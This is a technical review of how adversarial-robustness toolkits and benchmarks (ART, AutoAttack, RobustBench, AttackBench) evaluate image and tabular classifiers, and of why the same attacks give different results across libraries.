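| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 3 and batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem in all ten runs. Li and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the second term of the TRADES objective, which compares two sets of predictions rather than a prediction with the correct label. The network may learn to defeat the particular changes that its training attack makes. Some networks recovered by themselves later in training. For the others, the researchers recommend monitoring how well the attack converges and adding Gaussian noise to the training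 images when it converges badly.

These results mean that anyone using ART's TRADES trainer should check each finished network with AutoAttack, because a good result from one seed doesn't carry over to the next. They don't show that TRADES is a bad defence.

### Faulty gradients in tests of diffusion purification

Storing everything needed to compute exact gradients for diffusion purification takes too much memory. Testers can get round this by keeping only the intermediate images and recomputing the rest on the way back. Kassis and colleagues found errors in every earlier implementation of this technique that they examined:

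- Rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass.
- Some purifiers use the original image to guide the denoising, and the code ignored this route from the input to the loss.
- Testers averaged too few random samples, because standard attack code purified them one at a time.

Their own code corrects the first two errors and averages up to 128 purified samples per step on CIFAR-10.

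They also objected to how testers counted successes. Many studies purified each finished adversarial example only once. Suppose an image has a 30% chance of fooling the model each time the system purifies it. A single test will usually count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters for a spam filter because a sender can keep trying.

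Kassis and colleagues report robust accuracy below 17.19% when they use corrected gradients and count an attack as successful if it succeeds on any of several purifications of an image. An earlier study, *ADBM* (2024), attacked DiffPure using PGD with full gradients and found robust accuracy of 41–46%, depending on the denoising method. The stricter count probably explains part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it, because AutoAttack with the corrected gradients also did significantly better than earlier attacks when each image was purified only once.

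There is still some disagreement about the best attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging over all purifications pulls the attack in conflicting directions, so they target the most vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues reply that DiffHammer's code computes the gradients incorrectly, and that ordinary attacks work better when the gradients are correct. Both groups agree that testing only one purification understates the risk.

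*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) helps explain why these defences looked strong. Its white-box attacker also knew the random noise the defence would use. The study concluded that purifiers mostly avoid attacks through randomness and don't really remove the adversarial changes.

A newer purifier may do better. *TARO* reports much higher accuracy than older methods under the smooth-change attack by Kassis and colleagues, including on adversarial images made using another purifier. The test with those images is weak evidence, since adversarial images often fail against a defence they weren't made for. The main test averaged 20 random samples, far fewer than the 128 that Kassis and colleagues could use, so the result needs an independent check.

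### Which library defences are still useful

Adversarial training is the best starting point for a team that knows which small changes it wants to resist, and the baseline that any new defence should beat. Randomised smoothing suits cases where a proven ℓ2 robustness radius is worth the extra computation.

JPEG compression and output rounding belong in a test when the real product already uses them. HEART's tutorial *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* uses ART to attack an object detector with PGD and compares high and low JPEG quality. It's a convenient way to see how compression affects an image and the model's accuracy, but its results don't justify adding compression as a security measure. Output rounding can slow down attackers who rely on the model's scores, and a detector for adversarial inputs may catch attackers who don't know about it, but neither should be the main protection.

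Thermometer encoding, PixelDefend, Defense-GAN, total variance minimisation and defensive distillation are now mainly useful for reproducing old experiments. ART's documentation repeatedly warns about the limits of its defences, and its entry for JPEG compression links to the paper in which Athalye and colleagues broke it. The old defences also make good practice targets. A tester whose attack can't break thermometer encoding, which has 0% accuracy under a known attack, should fix that attack before trusting its results on anything new.

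## How the toolkits are used to benchmark a model

Testing a model takes several attack runs, each of which can reveal mistakes in the others. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues has a checklist for this, and every item on it would have exposed a flaw in at least one real evaluation. They warn against following it blindly, because a useless defence could pass every check, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not meet all of them.

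### Before the first attack

The tester first writes down the threat model, for example "white-box, untargeted, ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 1". Without one, nobody can disprove a claim of robustness, because the model's developers can dismiss any successful attack as one they never meant to resist. It's best to set the maximum change, ε (8/255 in this example), before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the value at which the model looks best.

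The tester next measures clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If it is lower than the developers reported, the preprocessing is probably wrong. Clean accuracy also shows how much a defence worsens the model's ordinary performance. If attacks are rare and do little harm, even a small loss may outweigh the defence's benefit. For a model that rejects suspicious inputs, the tester should plot clean accuracy at different rejection thresholds instead of giving a single figure.

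### From weak attacks to strong ones

FGSM is a good first attack because it needs only one gradient per image. If it has no effect at a moderate ε, the tester should check the wrapper before trying a slower attack. Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM should never be the only attack, since many defences resist it almost perfectly and still fail against other attacks.

The next attack is PGD, which should find at least as many errors as FGSM. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined a defence called Sabre and broke it by fixing one line of code. Sabre's developers had reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, and had not tried any adaptive, gradient-free or label-only attacks. They had also reported 30% accuracy at ε = 0.3 for the PGD defence they compared Sabre with, but the correct figure is above 90%.

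The tester then doubles the number of steps. If accuracy falls from 52% to 47%, the first run was too short, and the tester doubles the number again. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that needed a million. A threat model shouldn't limit the number of steps, because hardly any attacker could compute 100 gradients but not 1,000. Carlini and colleagues also cite earlier work that supports using at least ten random starting points.

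### Robust accuracy at different budgets

A plot of robust accuracy against ε can reveal a faulty attack. True robust accuracy never rises as ε grows, because a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does. If measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger ε.

The curve should continue until accuracy reaches zero. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1 and the test set has ten classes of equal size:

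- With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square. The model gives that square one label, which is correct for only a tenth of the images, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.
- With ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with a picture of another class, so accuracy should be 0%.

An attack that leaves 30% accuracy at ε = 0.5 has therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 20% of the test set. Evaluators use budgets this large to check the attack. They are a poor measure of the model's security, because ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

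To plot accuracy against ε, a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point on the curve, or a binary search over ε for each image. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run. If the attack has no upper limit on the size of the change, it should eventually succeed on every image, so the useful result is the median size of the change, not the success rate.

### Checks that don't rely on gradients

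The tester should also run at least one attack that uses only the model's scores, such as Square Attack, and one that uses only its labels, such as HopSkipJump. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so gradient attacks should find more errors. If they find fewer, the model is probably masking its gradients. Individual images are also worth checking, since even a weaker black-box attack may break some that PGD missed. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image, so a short run that fails is weak evidence of robustness.

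Random noise is a cruder way to check the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If any change within the allowed size makes the model misclassify an image on which PGD failed, the PGD attack needs fixing.

Two other checks weaken the defence on purpose. If the defence uses randomness, the tester fixes it to a single value and attacks again. If the defence has several parts, the tester removes the ones meant to provide security. In both cases the attack should succeed. If it still fails, something else is blocking it, and the earlier results don't show that the defence works.

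### Counting the images that survive every attack

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on 1,000 images:

| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| Classified correctly before any attack | 940 |
| Still correct under attack A | 600 |
| Still correct under attack B | 590 |
| Still correct under both | 560 |

Robust accuracy is 56%, the share of images that survived both attacks. Images must survive both because an attacker can try both on each image and needs only one to work. The stronger attack, B, gives 59% on its own, which is too high because 30 of the images that survived it did not survive A. Averaging the two results would give 59.5%, which is further off.

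In ART, the count looks like this:

```
survived = classifier.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
for attack in attacks:
    x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test, y=y_test)
    survived &= classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
robust_accuracy = survived.mean()
```

Each new attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. To save time, the tester can run each attack only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, as AutoAttack does. In an example from Croce and colleagues, the model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of those, and APGD with DLR loss broke one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 of the original 50, or 52%.

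The same model has 59.53% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, which uses the full AutoAttack. That attack is stronger and should have given a lower figure, so the difference must come from the small sample. The standard error is about seven percentage points with 50 images and about half a point with 10,000. Small samples are fine for finding mistakes in the setup but too noisy for ranking similar models.

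### What to report

Papernot and colleagues ask CleverHans users to report the library's version number, the attacks and all of their settings. Users also have to describe the model family and how they prepared the data, because the library does neither for them. The latest release is best unless a tester wants to compare a new result with an old one, in which case they should use the version that produced the old one.

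CleverHans version numbers have three parts, such as 2.1.0. The developers promised to raise the first number whenever a bug fix changed benchmark results, so users should compare only results from versions with the same first number. The rule is sensible but depends on the developers noticing that a fix affects the results.

The CleverHans technical report gives an example sentence for papers to use when reporting results. The sentence includes the version (2.1.0), the attack (FGSM), an ε of 0.3 and an accuracy of 97.9%. It omits the norm and the pixel scale, and it reports only FGSM, which Carlini and colleagues advise against using alone. A fuller report would also give the loss, step size, number of steps and restarts, number of test images, and the share of images the model classified correctly under every attack. Ideally, the defence's developers would also publish the trained model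 and a script that runs the whole defence on one input, so that others can attack the same system.

### ART's summary metrics

ART can also summarise robustness as a single number. Its empirical robustness metric measures how much an attack had to change the inputs it fooled:

```
average of ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖   over the inputs whose label changed
```

Leaving failed attacks out of the average can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack fools model C on only 10 of 100 images, with an average relative change of 0.05. The same attack fools model D on all 100, with an average relative change of 0.10. D gets the better score, although C withstood the attack on 90 images. If the attack never succeeds, ART returns 0, which looks like the score of an extremely fragile model.

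CLEVER estimates how far an input is from the nearest decision boundary without running an attack. For a given wrong class, it uses

```
(logit of the current label − logit of the wrong class) / steepest slope of that gap near x
```

If f in the toy classifier is the gap between two logits, its value at (3, 2) is 12 and its slope is 5 everywhere. CLEVER divides the gap by the slope to get 12/5 = 2.4, the exact ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. In a deep network the slope varies, so CLEVER measures it at random points near the input and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the maximum slope.

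A CLEVER score is an estimate and does not certify robustness, because it is too high if the sampling misses a steep region. Rounding the toy classifier's inputs makes the slope zero at almost every point. This suggests that no small change could fool the classifier, although changing each input by 1.51 was enough in the earlier example. Ian Goodfellow raised this objection to CLEVER in 2018.

Even a correct average can hide important differences. Suppose the smallest successful change is 1.0 for every image on one model, while on another it is 0.1 for half the images and 1.9 for the rest. Both average 1.0, but at ε = 0.5 the first model has 100% robust accuracy and the second has 50%. The curve of accuracy against ε shows this difference. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) complain that ART leaves users to choose and interpret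 its metrics.

### RobustBench

RobustBench removes most of these choices. Croce and colleagues fixed the budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves instead of relying on its developers' figures. A model has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients are generally not zero.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
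- It doesn't run an optimisation loop to make a prediction.

These rules exclude most defences based on rounding or randomness, including diffusion purifiers. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack is reliable against these defences, and they preferred accurate scores to a complete list. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it is weak.

To list a model on RobustBench, developers also have to publish a paper and share the trained model with the organisers, though they don't have to make the model public. RobustBench can temporarily list a model without this, marked as unverified. If another attack finds more errors than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy as well.

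AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. The organisers added the warning because AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of the model by Xiao and colleagues.

The table shows the best models in Croce and colleagues' downloadable collection, based on a copy of its tables dated 22 May 2026. The full leaderboard has a few more models.

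| Data | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary models have 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at these budgets. The best ℓ∞ result on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark's 2021 paper was 66.56%, and results have improved steadily since. The ImageNet budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the ImageNet result would be lower at 8/255.

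Small gaps between entries can come from the network instead of the defence. One training method from 2023 reaches 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16 but 67.31% with the smaller WideResNet-28-10. Extra training data also helps, and RobustBench marks the entries that use it. Newer defences may be missing, because the latest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024 and, as of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the project's last code update as March.

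Croce and colleagues' own tutorial shows that a good robustness score on one kind of test may not carry over to another. They tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model was 74.4% accurate, while the three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training made these models much worse in fog, although it helps on average across the kinds of image corruption they test.

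*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that the benchmark's budget of 8/255 is too large. It found that even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's changes at that size, and concluded that such attacks would rarely work in practice. This criticism is fair if the score is meant to predict attacks on a product with a detector. It is less convincing as a criticism of the benchmark, because RobustBench measures the classifier alone, and an attacker who knows about the detector can design changes to avoid it.

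### Several attack types and random changes

A model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes may still fail when an attacker rotates the image or shifts its colours. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark, tests models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including ℓp changes, spatial distortions and colour changes. MultiRobustBench found progress in average robustness, but all 16 defended models did worse than random guessing against the worst attack in the set. A report should include both average and worst-case results, because they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models.

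Some users don't expect an attacker at all. A factory camera may have to cope with sensor noise, in which case the useful question is how often small random changes cause an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure this as probabilistic robustness:

```
probability that the model gives the correct label to x + δ,   with δ drawn at random
```

If one in a thousand random changes to an image fools the model, its probabilistic robustness on that image is 99.9%, but a worst-case test counts the image as a failure. The probabilistic score depends on the distribution of the random changes, so the tester has to choose a distribution that resembles the noise in the real system.

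Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved resistance to random changes more than methods designed for that purpose did, and it also improved worst-case robustness. The specialised methods had higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test results, so they may still be the better choice for the factory camera.

### Tables of data

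TabularBench, a benchmark for neural networks that classify tabular data, uses attacks that respect constraints between features. These constraints matter because a small change can make a row in a table impossible, whereas an image with slightly altered pixels is still a valid image. For example, a loan's monthly payment has to agree with its amount, term and interest rate, and a customer must have a whole number of children and a single postcode. An ordinary ℓp attack ignores these rules, so some of the errors it finds could never occur in practice.

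Silva and colleagues built a tool called AURORA for the same kind of data. It runs five attacks, four of which need only the model's predictions. In the constrained versions, it rounds values that have to be whole numbers and keeps exactly one category active in each categorical field. It also gives less weight to changes that seem implausibly large. The threshold is

```
2 × number of categorical features  +  sum of |median| over the numerical features
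```

The threshold is 10 for one categorical feature and two numerical features with medians of 3 and 5. A change within that distance has full weight. The weight falls to 0.55 at a distance of 15 and to 0.05 at 25.

This is easy to compute, but the threshold is a crude measure of realism. A feature with a median of 0 adds nothing to the threshold, even if its values vary widely. The extra penalty for invalid rows applies only beyond the threshold, so a small but impossible change can keep its full weight. A tester who knows the rules for the data would do better to discard rows that break them.

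AURORA's worst-case report uses only the most effective attack for each goal. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, that would give 59% instead of 56%. Counting only the rows that survive every attack would be a stricter test.

### Armory and Dioptra

Government agencies have built software for running these evaluations repeatedly. DARPA, the US defence research agency, started its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to develop defences and test them under common conditions. The programme paid for Armory, a testing platform, and part of ART's development.

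An Armory user lists the dataset, model, attack, defence and metrics in a configuration file. Armory then runs the evaluation in a container, a package that includes fixed versions of the software it needs. ART supplies many of the attacks. A second team can run the same file in the same container, which avoids many differences in software versions and settings. This setup doesn't make a weak attack stronger, so users still have to adapt the attack to the defence.

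NIST's Dioptra does a similar job for a wider range of tests. Users can combine models, datasets, attacks and defences into experiments, and the platform records the settings and results so that an organisation can track what it tested and when. NIST built it to support the measurement part of its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance. Dioptra doesn't set a pass mark for robustness.

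### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics used.

In the article, robustness mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Systems must be as resilient to these as possible, which developers can achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

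Adversarial examples are treated as a cybersecurity issue. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, these systems must have technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

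Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a toolkit, norm, ε or minimum score. It calls for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A developer could use results from ART or AutoAttack as evidence that it tested for adversarial examples, but a high score would not prove that the system complies. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't show whether a hospital's system has a working backup or can detect poisoned training data.

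## Why the same attack gives different results in different libraries

Programmers who add PGD to a library must choose details that the attack's formula leaves open, such as which image to return, how many times to restart and how large a step to take by default. The same model can therefore have different robust accuracy under two libraries' versions of PGD, even when the tester has set up both wrappers correctly. Some of these differences are bugs, while others are sensible settings that suit some tests better than others.

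### Six ways an attack can fail

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient-based attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. For each, it gives an automatic test, called an indicator, and a fix.

| Failure | Indicator | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
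| The gradient is too noisy to follow | The loss changes sharply between nearby images | EOT |
| The attack discards a success | An earlier image fooled the model, but the returned one doesn't | Return the best image |
| The attack stops too early or has a bad step size | The loss was still improving at the end | More steps or a different step size |
| The attack targets a simplified copy of the defence | The result fools the copy but not the real system | Include the whole defence in the attack |
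| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

To detect noisy gradients, Pintor and colleagues compare the loss L₀ at an image with the losses Lᵢ at 100 random points very close to it:

```
V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / L₀,  capped at 1
```

Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the image and 0.3 and 0.9 at two nearby points. The relative changes are 40% and 80%, so their average, V, is 60%. The indicator is triggered when V reaches 10%. V averaged 41% on the k-Winners-Take-All defence and 0.06% on an adversarially trained network, so the exact threshold makes little difference.

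One indicator detects attacks that stopped too early by measuring how much of the total improvement in the best loss so far came in the last ten steps. If the best loss rises from 0.1 to 2.1 over 50 steps, and 0.1 of that rise comes in the last ten, the share is 5%. The indicator fires when the share reaches 1%, so it would flag this attack. It always flags a ten-step attack that makes any progress, because the last ten steps are the whole run.

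The researchers run the two gradient tests on ten images before the attack, since either problem the tests detect would waste a full run. After the attack, they check for discarded successes, early stopping and simplified copies. They remove the limit on how much the attack can change an image only if it still fails for no visible reason. Finding a better loss or including the whole defence still takes human judgement. The researchers also warn that a stronger attack may succeed even when no indicator detects a problem.

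### Returning the last image instead of the best

PGD can find an image that fools the model partway through a run and then move on to one that the model classifies correctly. The table shows a made-up three-step run.

| Step | Probability of correct label | Probability of best wrong label | Loss | Fools the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 0.11 | no |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 0.51 | no |
| 2 | 45% | 50% | 0.80 | yes |
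| 3 | 40% | 35% | 0.92 | no |

If an attack returns the image from step 3, it counts as a failure, even though the image from step 2 had already fooled the model. Returning the image with the highest loss doesn't help, because that image also comes from step 3. The attack has to check the label at every step and keep an image that fools the model.

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6 returned the last image, even if an earlier one was better. This fault can explain why a model's accuracy is lower under a tester's own PGD than under any of the libraries' versions with the same loss and number of steps. It can also make accuracy rise when the tester adds steps, because a longer run may end on a worse image. Since all four libraries had the fault, it can't by itself explain why their results differ from one another.

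It is unclear which of the four projects have since fixed the fault. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still reported that many libraries return the result of the last iteration, but it named no versions. Users can check their own version on a few images by turning off the random start, fixing the step size and running PGD with 1 step, then 2, and so on up to 40. On a deterministic model, each shorter run repeats the beginning of the 40-step run, so if a shorter run fools the model on an image where the 40-step run fails, the library is discarding successes. The check takes 820 gradient computations per image.

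If AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. This is harmless when the tester scores the same model that AutoAttack attacked. In a transfer test, however, it means AutoAttack discards images that almost fooled the surrogate and might have fooled the target.

### Seven defences tested again

Pintor and colleagues repeated the flawed original tests of seven defences, then corrected the faults they had detected with their indicators. They also ran APGD, which Croce and Hein designed to avoid PGD's problems with step size and loss. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on 100 images per defence.

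| Defence | Original test | Corrected test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Main corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 1 | 99 | 0 | logits instead of probabilities |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67 | 9 | 35 | 28 | averaged gradients, best image, more steps |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 0 | 12 | 12 | averaged gradients, best image, more steps |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 steps instead of 10 |
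| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77 | 1 | 3 | 68 | 100 steps instead of 50, sign of the gradient |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 1 | 51 | 70 | BPDA, PGD instead of DeepFool |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75 | 3 | 2 | 20 | more steps, a loss that avoids rejection |

Most of these falls came from several corrections at once, so they don't isolate the effect of returning the wrong image. For k-Winners-Take-All, the original attack had found a successful adversarial example for 23% of the images but discarded it. Keeping those examples would have lowered accuracy from 67% to about 44%, and the averaged gradients and extra steps account for the rest of the fall to 9%. Even 9% overstates the defense's robustness, since the stronger attack by Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy to 0.16%.

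Attacks on malware detectors can also discard a successful result. Pintor and colleagues repeated an attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, using 100 programs. MalConv detected 26% of the programs after the attack. For 12% of the programs, the attack had found a version that evaded detection and then discarded it. Returning the best version found would have lowered the detection rate to about 14%.

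APGD's results depended heavily on the loss. Cross-entropy hardly worked against distillation, while DLR broke it completely. Against Deep Neural Rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs, cross-entropy worked much better than DLR. That defence gives nearly equal scores to every class when an input is unlike its training data, so the denominator of DLR becomes tiny and the loss stops being useful. If one library's APGD uses cross-entropy by default and another's uses DLR, their results for the same defence could differ by more than 60 points even if neither library has a bug.

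Two details of these tests are uncertain. The researchers give the distillation budget as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another. They also write that the JPEG defence's accuracy fell to 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images; their results table has 1%. Neither problem changes the conclusion that the original tests were far too weak. As a control, the researchers used ordinary PGD to attack an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Accuracy was 0% and 48% respectively, and no indicator fired.

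Pintor and colleagues' claim that the evaluations of six newer defences were all unreliable is less convincing. With no limit on the size of the change, APGD failed on two to five out of ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the model by Stutz and colleagues. These failures show that APGD got stuck, but not that it missed adversarial examples at 8/255, where it searches a much smaller region. Removing the limit may itself cause failures, because APGD's first step is twice the budget and could turn every pixel black or white.

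### AttackBench

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. They took the code from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, Torchattacks and DeepRobust) and from the attacks' inventors. Their nine models were four ImageNet networks and these five for CIFAR-10:

- an undefended network
- one with a certified defence
- one by Stutz and colleagues, trained to resist unfamiliar attacks
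- k-Winners-Take-All
- one with adversarial training and data augmentation

AttackBench allowed each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or 1,000 steps for an attack that needs one of each per step. It counts the passes with a wrapper around the model. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no more progress.

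The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example the attack finds, so AttackBench doesn't penalise a library for returning the last image instead. Someone who runs the library normally may therefore get worse results than its score suggests.

The researchers kept each library's default settings, except for most versions of Carlini–Wagner, whose default number of steps exceeded the limit. For fixed-budget attacks, they added a search over ε, which makes it possible to compare these attacks with minimum-norm attacks. The search tries up to ten budgets, halving or doubling ε until it has one at which the attack succeeds and one at which it fails, then narrows the gap between them.

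The number of experiments in *AttackBench* is unclear. The AAAI 2025 version, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, gives a total of 815, as the preprint does, but lists 510 experiments on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, which add up to 650.

### Optimality

AttackBench compares each attack with a reference made from all the attacks together. For every image, the reference is the smallest successful change that any of them found. Each attack, and the reference, has a curve of robust accuracy against ε, and a smaller area under the curve means a stronger attack. The scores are:

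```
local optimality  = (a · ε₀ − area of attack) / (a · ε₀ − area of reference)
global optimality = average of local optimality over the models
```

Here a is clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference reduces accuracy to 0%. Both areas are computed from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image has a local optimality of 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ has 0%.

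Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and two attacks find changes of these sizes:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 2.75 | 3 | 2.5 |

Clean accuracy is 100% and ε₀ is 4. In this example the area under each curve equals the average change, so A's local optimality is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83%, and B's is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%. If A's local optimality on a second model is 97%, its global optimality is the average of its two scores, or 90%.

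Attack A has the higher optimality, but B is the better attack at ε = 3, where it leaves one of four images correctly classified and A leaves two. Optimality covers the whole range of budgets, so the attack with the highest optimality may not give the lowest robust accuracy at the budget a tester cares about. Optimality also depends on which attacks are compared, because adding one that finds smaller changes lowers the other scores.

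The best attacks came close to the reference. Global optimality, in per cent:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Optimality | Best on ImageNet | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | σ-zero | 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | APGD | 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, tied with APGD | 92.9 | DDN | 98.6 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD | 97.6 | targeted APGD | 99.2 |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack. On ImageNet under ℓ1, it was 0.7 points behind APGD and took about a third of the time. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size.

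AttackBench's developers have a stake in some of these results. Several of them invented σ-zero or DDN, and two of them wrote AdvLib, which also did well. Their code and data are public, so others can check the ranking.

### PGD in five libraries

FGSM had the same optimality in all five libraries that offered an ℓ∞ version, for example 56.2% on the undefended network. A one-step attack leaves programmers few choices. The results for ℓ∞ PGD, from the tables by Cinà and colleagues, varied much more:

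| Library | Undefended | Certified | Stutz et al. | k-Winners-Take-All | Augmented data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| Foolbox | 95.4 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 76.0 | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Torchattacks | 88.6 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 97.8 | 89.4 |
| DeepRobust | 86.0 | 94.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 97.9 | 89.1 |
| ART | 77.4 | 95.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 96.8 | 88.2 |

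ART's version of PGD was the weakest attack on the undefended network but the strongest on the certified model and k-Winners-Take-All. A general bug in ART's PGD would probably have weakened it on every model.

Default step sizes could explain this pattern. A fixed step of 2/255 is reasonable when ε is 8/255. If the search lowers ε to 0.5/255, each step is four times ε, so a pixel can only jump between the ends of its permitted range. Very small values of ε matter most for an undefended network, where three of the five libraries did badly. A tester who uses a single ε and chooses the step size to fit it would avoid this problem.

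AdvLib's good result doesn't extend to every norm. Its ℓ2 version of PGD averaged about 55% on the same five models, compared with 82% for ART's.

### APGD under ℓ1

The difference that Cinà and colleagues emphasise most is between versions of APGD under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10. The original code had a global optimality of 90.9%, and ART's had about 26%. The preprint's tables show how the averages came about:

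| Model | Original | AdvLib | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96 | 93 | 12 |
| Certified | 83 | 59 | 33 |
| Stutz et al. | 89 | 72 | 42 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 91 | 84 | 37 |
| Augmented data | 97 | 96 | 3 |
| Average | 90.9 | about 81 | 25.6 |

In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues attribute the 90.9% to AdvLib, but these figures show that it belongs to the original code.

ART's attack fooled the models on 98.8% of images when there was no limit on the size of its changes. It scored badly because those changes were much larger than necessary.

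Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART starts APGD from five random points by default, while the other two versions start from one. A search limited to 2,000 passes can try ten budgets with 200 passes each. Five full starts would use 1,000 passes per budget, so the search would end after two budgets.

Suppose the smallest ℓ1 change that fools a model on some image is 3, and the search begins at ε = 10, as it does in AttackBench:

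- With one start, the attack succeeds at 10 and 5, fails at 2.5 and continues between the last two. After ten budgets, the smallest one that worked is about 3.01.
- With five full starts, the attack succeeds at 10 and 5 and then runs out of passes, so it may report a change of size 5.

The same default would make the attack stronger in an ordinary test at one ε with enough passes for all five starts. ART's low score therefore does not mean that its code is wrong or that it would do badly in a standard robustness test.

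Results under ℓ2 support this explanation. On the undefended network, ART's APGD scored 95.8% and the original scored 97.9%. On the model trained with augmented data, ART's version scored only 54.3%, while the original scored 96.0%. If the code skips the remaining starts once an image is broken, extra starts should do the most harm on robust models, where early starts fail more often.

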